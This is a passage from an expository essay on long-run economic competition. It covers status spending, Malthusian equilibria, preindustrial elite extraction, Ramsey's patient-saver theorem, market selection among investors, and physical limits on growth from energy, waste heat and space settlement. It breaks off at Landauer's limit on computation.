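### When rank leaves room for other ends

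Growth can increase the supply of grain or land, but not of rank. Even a society rich enough to give everyone a palace would have only one tallest palace. People who value being first for its own sake cannot all have what they want, even if growth never stops and nobody threatens them.

This rivalry does not necessarily use up everything. Suppose a household spends 30 of its 100 units of income on rank, and its income then grows eightfold. If it still spends 30% on rank, it has 560 units for everything else, up from 70. If it spends half of each additional unit on rank, it has 420. It stays at 70 only if it spends the whole increase on rank. The Dutch neighbours bought newer cars but did not change most of their spending, and Bertrand and Morse found that others matched only about a quarter of the percentage rise in spending by the rich. Both findings are far from the case in which the whole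 increase goes to rank.

The danger is greater when rank determines who gets something people need. Frank suggests that humans evolved to care about rank because there was always some food, even in a famine, and the people with the most resources got it. In his modern example, a family that fails to keep up with local spending on housing has to send its children to below-average schools. Buying a larger house is then partly contest spending, and the family can't avoid it just by caring less about status. Building enough good schools would remove that reason to compete, though it still wouldn't give everybody a place at the best school.

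If a household that loses only ends up with a smaller house, status spending is consumption for that household and doesn't decide who survives. It can even work against the competition to accumulate, because families that spend to keep up save less and fall behind in wealth. The Canadian bankruptcies are an extreme example.

If people rank one another by the wealth they hold instead of the wealth they display, competition for rank discourages spending. A yacht may impress a man's neighbours, but buying it shrinks his fortune. If he wants the largest fortune, he has to keep saving for as long as a rival does.

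## What preindustrial economies spent beyond subsistence

Before industry, most gains in output supported more people instead of larger fortunes. Thomas Malthus described the process in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). But the same societies also built temples, palaces and aqueducts, so preindustrial history is the treadmill argument's best case only on a simple reading, in which families used any surplus to feed more children for thousands of years.

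### How population growth uses up a gain

Suppose the farmers of a valley get better ploughs. Harvests rise while the population stays the same, so income per head goes up. Better-fed families have more children and lose fewer of them, so the population grows. Because the valley has no more land than before, each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the last, and income per head falls. Population growth stops when income is back at the level where births equal deaths. The valley then has more people, each about as well off as before the ploughs came. Economists call this state a Malthusian equilibrium.

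How much the population grows after technique improves depends on how quickly the returns to labour diminish. If income per head is proportional to A/√H, where A measures technique and H is the number of people, doubling A doubles income at first. The population must then quadruple to bring income back to its original level. *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (Wu 2015) applies this formula to the period between the first farms and the first factories. The world's population grew about a thousandfold in that time, which would have required food-producing technique to improve about thirtyfold.

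The income at which births equal deaths can be above subsistence. Suppose that at twice subsistence there are 35 births and 35 deaths a year per 1,000 people, and that raising income by half of subsistence adds 2.5 births and prevents 2.5 deaths. If people start to marry later and there are 5 fewer births per 1,000 at every income, the population shrinks until income reaches 2.5 times subsistence. A new disease that causes 5 more deaths per 1,000 at every income raises income by the same amount, but people live shorter lives. Average life expectancy in a constant population is 1,000 divided by the yearly deaths per 1,000, so it is about 31 years with later marriage and 27 with the disease.

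### Incomes and wages before 1800

If Malthus was right, better technology should have produced denser populations but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. They used the date each society took up farming as a proxy for its technology. Countries with better technology or better land had denser populations, but their incomes per head were not significantly higher. Collins, in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*, notes that the result holds after controlling for geography and climate, and with a more direct but possibly less reliable measure of technology.

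The weak point of this test is its income figures, which come from the economist Angus Maddison. Wu suspects that a Malthusian presumption influenced Maddison's guesses about the distant past. To the extent that it did, the test would only reproduce his assumption.

The economic historian Gregory Clark went further and claimed that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC. Evidence on wages gives this claim some support. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, an ACOUP essay by a historian of Rome, describes downward pressure on wages before the great plagues and often upward pressure after them, most clearly around the Black Death. But Wu notes that income and population growth were only weakly related in the English data.

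Newer reconstructions of national income also contradict the flat trend. By the estimates Wu collects, income per head doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500, while Italy and Spain stagnated or declined. England's growth averaged 0.16% a year, or about 10% over sixty years, so few people would have noticed it in their lifetimes. Wu still thinks Europe as a whole did not regain its Roman level of income until perhaps the eve of the Industrial Revolution. This evidence fits long swings around a low level better than a flat trend.

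Such swings happen partly because populations adjust slowly. At 0.5% growth a year, the fourfold increase in the valley would take about 280 years. ACOUP argues that a plague, an invasion or another improvement in technique often came before a population had caught up with the last improvement. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, which suggests that most societies were still approaching their ceiling, or that the ceiling kept moving.

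### How much an elite could take

*Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) calculates how much a ruling class could take while leaving everyone else enough to survive. Suppose average income is α times the minimum a person needs to survive. If everyone outside a very small elite gets only that minimum, they receive 1/α of all income and the elite gets the remaining (α − 1)/α. The elite's share is a third when α is 1.5, half when α is 2, and four-fifths when α is 5.

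The same expression gives the highest possible *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that is 0% when all incomes are equal and 100% when one person has all the income. Milanovic and his co-authors call the curve of these maximum values the *inequality possibility frontier*, and actual inequality as a percentage of the maximum the *extraction ratio*.

They calculated both for 28 societies, mostly from lists of social classes with estimated incomes, and otherwise from sources such as tax records and censuses of occupations. They set subsistence at $300 a year in 1990 prices. The table gives some of their results.

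| Society | Average income as a multiple of subsistence (α) | Income above subsistence | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 53% | 75% |
| Byzantium, 1000 | 1.8 | 44% | 94% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 2.1 | 53% | 69% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 79% | 57% |
| Holland, 1732 | 6.8 | 85% | 72% |
| Moghul India, 1750 | 1.8 | 43% | 113% |
| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 44% | 55% |
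| Kenya, 1914 | 1.5 | 34% | 97% |

On average, 61% of income was above subsistence, and the extraction ratio was 77%, compared with 44% for modern countries in the same territories. If a tiny elite takes part of the surplus and everyone else shares the rest equally, the extraction ratio is the elite's share of the surplus. Under that assumption, the Roman elite received 75% of the surplus, or about 39% of all income. This is only a rough guide, because real societies had many levels of wealth.

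The estimates depend heavily on the figure for subsistence. At Maddison's figure of $400, the Roman surplus falls from 53% of income to about 37%. Maddison also supplied most of the income figures, so doubts about his work apply here too. The ratio above 100% for Moghul India may be a measurement error, or it may mean that some people were getting too little to live on. Milanovic and colleagues point out that nobody can stay below subsistence for long.

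A large surplus is compatible with Malthus's mechanism. Suppose a lord seizes a valley and takes half of every harvest. The peasants go hungry, and their numbers fall until those who remain earn as much as their ancestors did. If output per person is A/√H, where H is the population, the population falls to a quarter of its former size and the harvest to half. The lord then has a quarter of the original harvest to spend each year, as long as he can hold the valley with far fewer people.

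### What the surplus bought

Surplus grain can feed people who do not farm, and in preindustrial societies the elite mostly decided what those people did. ACOUP lists warfare, monumental building and elite extravagance among the main uses of the surplus.

Many states spent a large part of their budgets on armies. This was mostly contest spending, since armies defended land from neighbours or took it from them. Courts, temples and art are harder to classify. A king might enjoy a banquet that also kept his nobles loyal, and a temple could matter deeply to its worshippers while persuading them that the king ruled by divine right. A village feast was consumption if the villagers paid for it, but a lord who paid might have been trying to prevent unrest, since rebellion and the cost of policing limited how much he could take. The surplus estimates include what the rich spent to stay rich as well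 as what they consumed, so they give only an upper limit on their consumption.

Ordinary people got some of the surplus too. Rome's baths and aqueducts served the urban poor, and its workshops made large amounts of cheap pottery. ACOUP compares two households that a Malthusian who counts only food would call equally well off, since each gets 3,000 calories per person a day. One has a plastered house with a tiled roof, a good collection of pots and clean water from an aqueduct, while the other has a mud hut with a thatched roof, no pottery and water from the local well.

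Spending of this kind is older than farming. Graeber and Wengrow's *Unfreezing the Ice Age* describes grand communal buildings and rich burials that hunter-gatherers made between about 50,000 and 15,000 BC. The burials range from the Dordogne in France to the Don in Russia. Treasure in a grave cannot feed or defend anyone, although a lavish funeral may have raised the heirs' standing.

### Luxuries and selection among groups

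Wu turns the contrast between the two households into a model. He divides goods into *subsistence* goods, which help people to survive and have children, and *luxuries*, which people value but which add much less to population growth. The division is relative, so beef is a luxury compared with potatoes and a subsistence good compared with diamonds. Population growth pushes subsistence goods per head back to the level that keeps numbers constant, but it does not fix how many luxuries people have with them. In equilibrium, the average person's welfare is

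U = x × (B/A)^β × (β/(1 − β))^β

where x is the amount of subsistence goods per person that keeps the population constant, A and B are the productivities of subsistence and luxury production, and β is the fraction of spending that goes on luxuries.

If β is 30%, doubling B permanently raises welfare by 23%. Doubling A lowers it by 19%, because the population grows until food per head is back where it was, leaving fewer luxuries for each person. A stronger taste for luxuries also raises living standards for those who remain, because people give up some food for luxuries and the population shrinks. In Wu's account, the people who lose are those who die as a result and those who are never born.

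Wu's evidence from England in the three centuries before 1800 fits this division. The prices of barley and oats, which the poor ate, accounted for almost all the effect of real wages on births and deaths, though these grains made up only about 10% of the economy. The price of wheat, beef, cotton or candles hardly mattered to population growth. Wages in different places also look more alike when measured in food than in other goods. In the late eighteenth century, a day's wage bought 7 kg of grain in both Vienna and southern England, but it was worth 3 grams of silver in Vienna and 8.3 in England.

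Wu expects luxury production to improve faster than subsistence production, since artisans can divide their labour more finely than farmers and keep their inventions secret more easily. In the model, with β at 30%, living standards would have risen twentyfold over 10,000 years if luxury productivity had grown just 0.1 percentage points a year faster than subsistence productivity. Wu therefore has to explain why living standards did not climb.

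His answer is selection among groups. People tend to move from places with plenty of food but few luxuries to places with many luxuries, and they bring their techniques and habits with them. Societies that spend heavily on luxuries also attract invaders. In Wu's simulations, living standards rise steadily without such selection, but a slight bias in migration is enough to stop the rise.

This is the treadmill argument applied to groups instead of investors. A society can enjoy luxuries for centuries, but it has fewer people than it could support, and more austere neighbours may replace it. The simulations show only that selection could have held living standards down. Wu reaches this explanation partly by rejecting three others. If the English and Dutch reconstructions are right, there is also less stagnation to explain. In an earlier paper with three co-authors, Wu used a similar model to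 question whether the trap existed.

*Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu, 2022) models two groups of foragers in which the larger one occupies more land. Whether the larger group drives out the smaller depends on the elasticity of relative land with respect to relative population, the percentage by which a group's land rises relative to its rival's when its relative population rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.5, a group twice as large as its rival holds 1.4 times as much land. Its members have less land each than the rival's, which slows their growth, so the smaller group can survive. At 1.5, the larger group holds 2.8 times as much land and has more per member, so its lead keeps growing.

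### Hanson's dream time

Robin Hanson's essay *This is the Dream Time* (2009) treats present abundance as a short break between two long periods near subsistence. Income per head has risen recently only because output has grown faster than population. Hanson argues that this cannot last, because even if income doubled only once a century, it would multiply by about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, while the galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

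Population could still catch up with economic growth. People in richer nations have fewer children, but some groups there, such as the Anabaptist Hutterites, grow much faster. If their descendants keep having large families, they will eventually outnumber everybody else, and incomes will fall towards subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it. Assadi also raises this possibility. Hanson calls the present a dream time because wealth lets people keep false beliefs and habits that selection would otherwise eliminate.

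*Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?* considers a fast-growing religious town as a possible example of what Hanson has in mind. According to the essay, the town's population grew from 7,400 in 1990 to 18,300 in 2005. At that rate, it would exceed 10 billion after about 220 more years. The town is not in a Malthusian equilibrium now, because its population is still growing, but no fixed supply of land could support such growth for long.

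ACOUP argues against Malthus that birth rates have fallen in nearly every society that has grown richer and better educated. The essay forecasts that world population will peak at about 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many. This is a good answer for the next hundred years, but Hanson's argument concerns much longer periods and the minorities that do not follow the trend. The trend is also biologically strange, since other species breed faster when conditions improve. ProSocial World's *Why as people get richer do they have fewer children* reports research by Anna Goodman and colleagues which suggests that the behaviour is as maladaptive as it looks. If so, selection should work against it.

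A reader's comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggests that groups with large families need not take over the population, because their children may keep leaving for the low-fertility culture around them. If every couple in a sect raises six children and four of them leave, the sect stays the same size. But a sect that kept three would grow by half each generation, so the balance would hold only while no group learned to keep more of its children.

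*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander 2014) describes traps in which competitors sacrifice one value after another to get ahead. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold this process back, but Alexander expects technology to weaken all three. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that people can escape these traps if they are even slightly less than completely selfish. Some generosity may be enough where selfish choices cause the trap, but it helps less against population growth, because a generous family with two children still leaves fewer descendants than a generous family with six.

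Hanson expects people near subsistence to be basically happy, and in his book *The Age of Em* he reassures readers that almost all animals and most humans before the last few centuries lived on such wages. Econlib (2016) replies that his attempts to calm readers consistently backfire. Even if most people once lived near subsistence, average income in the preindustrial societies that Milanovic and his co-authors studied was between 1.5 and 6.8 times the subsistence level. A return to Malthusian conditions could therefore leave a large surplus, though a few owners might control most of it.

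In *Dreamtime Drift*, written about 15 years after the essay, Hanson criticises himself for different reasons. He had noticed that selection is weaker now, but had not thought much about how its effects might change during the present era or how painful a return to stronger selection might be.

### Agents that can choose their own numbers

Preindustrial families could marry later, but they had no reliable way to choose how many descendants they would have. If agents do have that choice and all hold their numbers constant, population growth won't push income back down, and they can spend every later gain on what they value.

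They may also be able to multiply much faster. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines *uploads*, human minds running on computers. Because copying them would be fast and cheap, he expects selection to become a powerful force again and wages to fall, although total wealth would rise. Slow human reproduction allowed centuries of plenty after each improvement, but with uploads the plenty would last only as long as it takes to build more computers.

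Even if most agents limit their numbers, one lineage that keeps multiplying can make the others poorer, depending on whether they live on their own harvests or on wages. Suppose two groups of equal size each own half of a valley. A keeps its numbers constant, and B doubles in every generation. After three generations, B's people outnumber A's by eight to one, and each has an eighth of the land that their great-grandparents had. A's people still have as much land as before, so B's growth doesn't reduce their harvests, but if they live on wages, B's workers can undercut them.

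The population argument therefore applies most strongly to agents who live by their labour or cannot defend their land. Most preindustrial peoples fit one or both descriptions, and foragers lost their land to farmers because they could not keep the farmers out. A's people are safe from B's numbers only while B respects the boundary. Even then, they must limit their own population growth, or A's half will be divided among ever more heirs.

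## Rival savers under secure property

Suppose that property changes hands only when both sides agree, so nobody can steal or conquer, and that nobody can win by having more children. The treadmill argument still applies, because families that save can buy what spendthrift families sell. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out who would own everything in the end.

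### How the most patient family gets the capital

Ramsey imagined families that last forever and differ in their discount rates. A family saves while its savings earn more than its discount rate, and spends them when they earn less. Suppose two families have discount rates of 1% and 4%, and capital earns 6% a year after wear and tear. Both families save at first. As capital accumulates, each new machine adds less to output than the last, so the return falls. Once it drops below 4%, the impatient family spends more than its income and gradually sells its capital. The patient family keeps saving until the return falls to 1%, and by then it owns all the capital.

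Ramsey concluded that society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By *bliss* he meant the greatest enjoyment income can buy. He assumed a finite income could buy this, so several thrifty families could reach bliss, stop saving and each own part of the capital. The improvident sink to subsistence because they can borrow against their future wages, and interest eventually takes everything except what they need to stay alive.

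Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, assumed that such borrowing was impossible. He proved that the economy then has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household consumes exactly its wages. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that the economy reaches this state if households can adjust their saving continuously. The most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time, even if it started with nothing but its wages. This result may not hold when households make decisions only once a period. Mitra and Sorger cite an example in which the most patient household keeps returning to zero capital.

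All this depends on families that never die out or change their preferences. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs. They save when young and spend it all before they die, so no fortune lasts long enough to absorb the others. He thought his most serious omission was the chance of wars and earthquakes, which can destroy a fortune as well as the interest on it. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) adds a steady flow of newcomers who arrive with no capital. In this model, less patient families can sometimes keep part of the capital. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can make this happen.

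### What the winner consumes

Let k be the amount of capital and k^α the output it produces with a fixed amount of labour. In a competitive market, α is also the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. A fraction δ of the capital wears out each year. The winner, whose discount rate is ρ, stops adding capital when the return on another unit, after wear, equals ρ:

αk^(α−1) − δ = ρ

From then on, the economy only has to replace what wears out, which is δk a year. As a fraction of output, this is

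δk / k^α = αδ / (ρ + δ)

If α is a third, δ is 5% and ρ is 1%, the economy saves about 28% of its output. The fraction rises if the winner is more patient, but only towards a third as ρ falls to zero. At least two thirds of output therefore goes to consumption, however patient the winner is.

In Becker's economy, workers receive two thirds of output as wages. The winner, which owns the capital, receives the other third and spends most of it on replacing machines. This leaves it 5.6% of output to consume, plus any wages it earns. It gets to consume the full 72% of output only if it also owns whatever else production requires, such as land, or machines that can do the workers' jobs.

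In either case, the winner consumes its entire income after replacement costs. It has no reason to save more, and no rival wants to save at a return of 1%. If two families tie for most patient, both can do this indefinitely, and the division of capital between them stays fixed.

The winner consumes less if capital earns a larger share of income. With α at 0.9 and the other figures unchanged, the economy saves 75% of its output and consumes 25%.

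### The golden rule and wasted capital

If the amount of capital stays constant, yearly consumption is k^α − δk. More capital raises consumption as long as an additional machine produces more each year than it loses to wear. Consumption is therefore highest where αk^(α−1) = δ. At this level of capital, which economists call the golden rule, the return after wear is zero and the economy saves the fraction α of its output. The table shows the long-run results of different saving rates when α is a third and δ is 5%.

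| Output saved | Capital | Output | Consumption | Return after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5% (discount rate of 4%) | 7.1 | 1.92 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 27.8% (discount rate of 1%) | 13.1 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1% |
| 33.3% (golden rule) | 17.2 | 2.58 | 1.72 | 0% |
| 50% | 31.6 | 3.16 | 1.58 | −1.7% |
| 100% | 89.4 | 4.47 | 0 | −3.3% |

An owner with a discount rate of 1% stops accumulating at about three quarters of the golden-rule capital stock, the level that gives the highest lasting consumption. The economy still gets 99% of that maximum. Accumulating beyond the golden rule increases output but lowers lasting consumption.

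Edmund Phelps suspected in 1962 that an economy whose capital stays above the golden rule level wastes consumption, and in 1965 he published a proof based on one by Tjalling Koopmans. Debraj Ray's *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* states that if capital remains above that level in the long run, some other plan from the same starting point gives at least as much consumption at every date and more at some date. For example, the economy in the table that saves half its output could consume 14.4 of its 31.6 units of capital at once, equal to nine years of its usual consumption, and then consume 1.72 units a year forever instead of 1.58.

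Ray also found cases in which an owner would want to stay above the golden rule, but they require a technology whose returns rise over some ranges and an owner with unusual tastes. In his example, small amounts of consumption are almost worthless to the owner, who therefore alternates between consuming a lot and consuming nothing. An owner who values each extra unit of consumption less than the last never settles above the golden rule.

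### An owner who never consumes

Every saver in Ramsey's model saves in order to consume eventually. A hoarder instead values only the size of its holdings and reinvests everything, so it keeps saving even when capital earns only 0.1%. As the return falls below each rival's discount rate in turn, that rival sells to the hoarder.

The outcome depends on who receives the rest of the economy's income. If the hoarder owns only the capital and other people keep their wages, it receives a third of output and reinvests all of it. A third of output is the golden-rule saving rate, so the workers consume 1.72 units a year, the most that any constant amount of capital can provide. The hoarder consumes nothing.

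To go past the golden rule, the hoarder needs some of the other two thirds of income. If that income comes from land, the hoarder can buy the land. A family with a 4% discount rate values a field at about 25 years' rent, and the hoarder will pay more because it does not discount the future and new machines earn it almost nothing. If the income is wages, the hoarder can lend to the workers and collect their future pay as interest. Mitra and Sorger cite a 1982 proof by Truman Bewley that, when households can borrow against future pay like this, all but the most patient consume nothing after some finite time. If the most patient owner doesn't consume either, nobody in the economy consumes anything.

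The hoarder then invests all output because it has no other use for it, even though each additional machine produces less than it takes to replace it. Capital rises to more than five times its golden-rule level, but output rises to only 1.7 times its golden-rule level, and all of it goes into replacing worn-out machines. This is the worst case of the waste described by the Phelps–Koopmans theorem, and the treadmill argument holds here even though nobody has taken anything by force.

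But rivals can prevent this by refusing to sell. Suppose land earns the two thirds of income that doesn't go to capital, and a family owns half the land and lives on the rent. The family receives a third of output for as long as its title is safe. The hoarder reinvests the other two thirds, and its capital levels off at about 49 units. The family can then consume 1.22 units a year, compared with 0.86 at the golden rule, because the hoarder's machines make the land more productive. A family that doubted its heirs' patience could put the land in a trust that forbids them to sell it. A law against pledging future wages would protect workers in a similar way.

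The hoarder therefore ends up with everything only if its rivals are impatient enough to sell and the law lets them. A rival that did not discount the future would not want to sell, though it might have trouble deciding when to start consuming.

### Returns that never fall

Ramsey's and Becker's results both require the return on capital to fall as capital accumulates. The economist Takashi Hayashi describes what happens if the interest rate is fixed instead. Households with discount rates above the interest rate see their wealth dwindle to nothing or to subsistence, while those with lower discount rates grow richer without limit. Several families can then keep accumulating, like investors A and B in the earlier table. The more patient ones hold an ever-growing share of total wealth, but their saving does not lower the return for everybody else.

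Some recent work applies these ideas to economies run by AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) agrees with Trammell and Patel that under full automation, long-run incomes depend only on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could keep the biggest savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's by requiring individuals to spend a minimum each year, as foundations must. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that accumulation still ends when the return falls to what savers require for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5% a year. Accumulation could continue for ever only if returns stayed above that level, and rapid progress tends to lower them by making last year's machines obsolete. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) deals with the years before such AI arrives. If households expect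 richer households to get more of the AI labour when it arrives, they have another reason to save now. When the allocation is proportional to wealth, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. Such saving is partly contest spending, since it affects who gets the labour.

### Patience and accurate beliefs

Families in real markets also disagree about what will happen, and a careful saver can still lose a fortune by betting on the wrong outcome. Economists have studied which investors survive when they differ in both patience and beliefs.

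*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), a survey by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, summarises an early result they obtained in 1992. In their model, each investor follows a fixed rule for how much to save and how to divide the savings among bets. An investor who saves at the highest rate and divides the savings according to the true probabilities eventually holds all the wealth. Gamblers know a version of this betting rule as the *Kelly rule*, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible on average in the long run.

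Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, let investors choose their own saving to suit their preferences. They assumed complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. If the economy's total output stays within fixed bounds, only discount rates and beliefs determine who survives. In the simplest case, with independent events such as coin tosses, each investor has a survival index:

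index = log β − I

Here β is what a unit of satisfaction next year is worth to the investor today, so a patient investor has a β close to 1. The term I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and is zero if they are right. The consumption of any investor whose index is below the highest in the market tends to zero.

A patient investor with a mistaken belief can outlast a less patient one whose belief is correct. Suppose investors bet once a year on a fair coin, and one of them thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. This mistake lowers the investor's index by 0.02, the same effect as raising its discount rate by about two percentage points. If its discount rate is 1%, its index is −0.030. An investor who knows the coin is fair but has a discount rate of 4% vanishes, because its index is lower, at −0.039.

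When markets are incomplete, accurate beliefs can be a disadvantage. Investors who are too optimistic about an asset bid up its price. Better-informed investors see that saving now earns a low return, so they consume more instead. This choice best serves their own preferences, but the optimists may end up with all the wealth.

### Winners in growing and stationary economies

In a growing economy, which preferences survive also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to a family as the family gets richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ. A family with a high γ that expects to be rich later sees little point in saving to be richer still. Economists usually call γ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that it would have the same effect on survival in an economy with no risk.

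If output grows at a yearly rate g, their survey adds (1 − γ)g to the survival index. Among investors with accurate beliefs, the one with the lowest ρ + γg then wins. An investor earning a return equal to this sum would choose to have its consumption grow exactly as fast as the economy. Suppose A has a discount rate of 1% and a γ of 3, and B has a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1.

| Growth of the economy | Return A requires | Return B requires | Winner | Loser's consumption in the long run |
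|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 7% | 5% | B | A's rises by 1.3% a year |
| None | 1% | 3% | A | B's falls by 2% a year |

B is less patient than A but wins while the economy grows, and A wins once growth stops. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) finds that in a growing economy, even slight differences in such preferences can let an investor dominate the market despite persistently and badly wrong beliefs.

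People who compare themselves with others also have an advantage in some growing economies. Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, models investors who judge their consumption against a general standard of living that rises with output. If γ is above 1 and the investors are otherwise alike, the one who cares most about this standard survives. The rising standard makes later consumption more valuable to such investors, so they save more. The wish to keep up led the neighbours of Dutch lottery winners to buy newer cars, but it can also lead people to accumulate.

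These processes may take a very long time. Yan's calculations suggest that markets eliminate investors with wrong beliefs extremely slowly. In the example with 2% growth, A's consumption relative to B's halves only about once a century, while A's own consumption nearly quadruples over the same period.

Losing share is worse after growth stops, because an investor whose share tends to zero must then eventually consume almost nothing. B could prevent this at any time by spending only what its remaining assets earn, but it discounts the future at 3% and earns a return of 1%, so it prefers to spend the assets too.

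## Physical limits on growth in energy and computation

Whether output is still growing can determine which saver ends up owning the economy and how much the loser has left to consume. Physics gives a strong reason to think growth must stop. Production uses energy, and energy use that rises by a fixed percentage every year exhausts even enormous supplies within a few thousand years.

### From present energy use to the whole galaxy's

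In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy extrapolates world energy use at a growth rate of 2.3% a year. This is roughly the rate of the past century, and it makes the arithmetic easy because energy use grows tenfold every hundred years.

The world used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or trillion watts. The Sun gives off 20 trillion times as much. If energy use grew tenfold every century, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,330 years. The galaxy has some 100 billion stars. If each were as bright as the Sun, energy use would match their combined output in about 2,430 years.

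The Earth would become too hot long before that. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so waste heat raises the average temperature by

ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/S)^(1/4) − 1]

where T is the present temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre, and Q is the waste heat per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put Q at only 0.04 watts today, compared with 2.7 watts for the greenhouse effect that people have caused. But if Q grows tenfold each century, it will warm the planet by about 11°C in 300 years.

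The table applies these formulas to three growth rates, starting from 19 TW. The first row uses an estimate from Murphy's blog post *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011) that solar panels on all the world's land could supply 7,000 TW.

| Milestone | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 1.7% (the 2025 rate) | Years at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals the output of solar panels on all land | 260 | 350 | 590 |
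| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6°C | 270 | 370 | 630 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 42°C | 370 | 500 | 850 |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth | 400 | 540 | 920 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 1,330 | 1,820 | 3,080 |
| Energy use equals the output of 100 billion Suns | 2,430 | 3,320 | 5,620 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6°C because a rapid rise of that size might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and 42°C because at about that point an Earth-like planet could start losing its water. Cutting the growth rate by more than half only slightly more than doubles the time it takes to reach these limits.

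Solar power helps somewhat, because panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the planet would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels add about 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they collect. But covering the entire planet with panels would warm it by about 27°C. The panels also could not collect more than the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so growth beyond that has to take place in space.

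Murphy expects energy use to stop growing much sooner, perhaps within decades, because a rising population and fossil fuels drove its past growth and neither can continue to do so.

### Why settling space does not keep growth exponential

The last step in Murphy's calculation, taking over a galaxy in 1,100 years, is impossible because light takes about 100,000 years to cross that galaxy.

Suppose settlers spread out from the Sun in every direction at a fixed speed v. After t years they have reached a volume of

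V = (4/3)π(vt)³

Dividing the yearly increase in V by V gives a growth rate of 3/t, which doesn't depend on the ships' speed. Faster ships reach more stars by any given date, but even at the speed of light the growth rate falls to 2.3% after 130 years, 1% after 300 and 0.03% after 10,000.

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, attributes this to crowding. Every settlement takes up room, so those in the interior have nowhere nearby to send their offspring. Along a single line of planets, each settlement could on average found only one useful new settlement, however many colony ships it built. The galaxy is a fairly flat disc, so once settlers have filled its thickness they can spread only sideways, and the growth rate drops to 2/t. The expansion of the universe slows growth further and puts most galaxies permanently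 out of reach.

Slower growth also means that investors who consume lose less of their share to those who don't. Take the earlier investors A, who reinvests everything, and B, who consumes a fifth of the return, and suppose they have equal resources in year 300 of the expansion. If the return stayed at 1%, A would have about 270 million times as much as B by year 10,000. If the return is instead 3/t, A would have only about eight times as much. This assumes that consuming a fifth of the return only slows B's growth by a fifth. If a small delay means that B reaches a star after it has been taken, B could lose far more.

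### Karnofsky's count of atoms

Economic output might keep growing after energy use has stopped growing, if people learn to do more with each joule. Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) therefore compares the size of the economy with the number of atoms in the galaxy. It assumes growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the United States. After 8,200 years, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, even if all its mass is counted as hydrogen, the lightest element, and nobody could have travelled beyond it by then. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

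In *Limits to growth* (2009), Hanson did a calculation for the whole world economy as well as the one for income per head. The economy was doubling about every fifteen years. According to the passage quoted in *The future of growth*, if that rate continued for ten thousand years, each atom would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

The conclusion hardly depends on the exact growth rate. At 0.2% a year, the economy would reach Karnofsky's limit in about 81,000 years, which is still less time than humans have existed. Karnofsky also takes seriously the possibility that digital minds or advanced AI will make the economy double every year or even every month. Yearly doubling could last at most about 250 years, and monthly doubling at most about 20. He also considers a collapse from which the economy never recovers its present growth rate. So he expects stagnation, an explosion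 of growth or a collapse, and growth of a few per cent a year doesn't last ten thousand years in any of these cases.

### Limits on computation

Hanson's uploads would live on computers, and in an economy of such minds the amount of computation might matter more than the number of atoms. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

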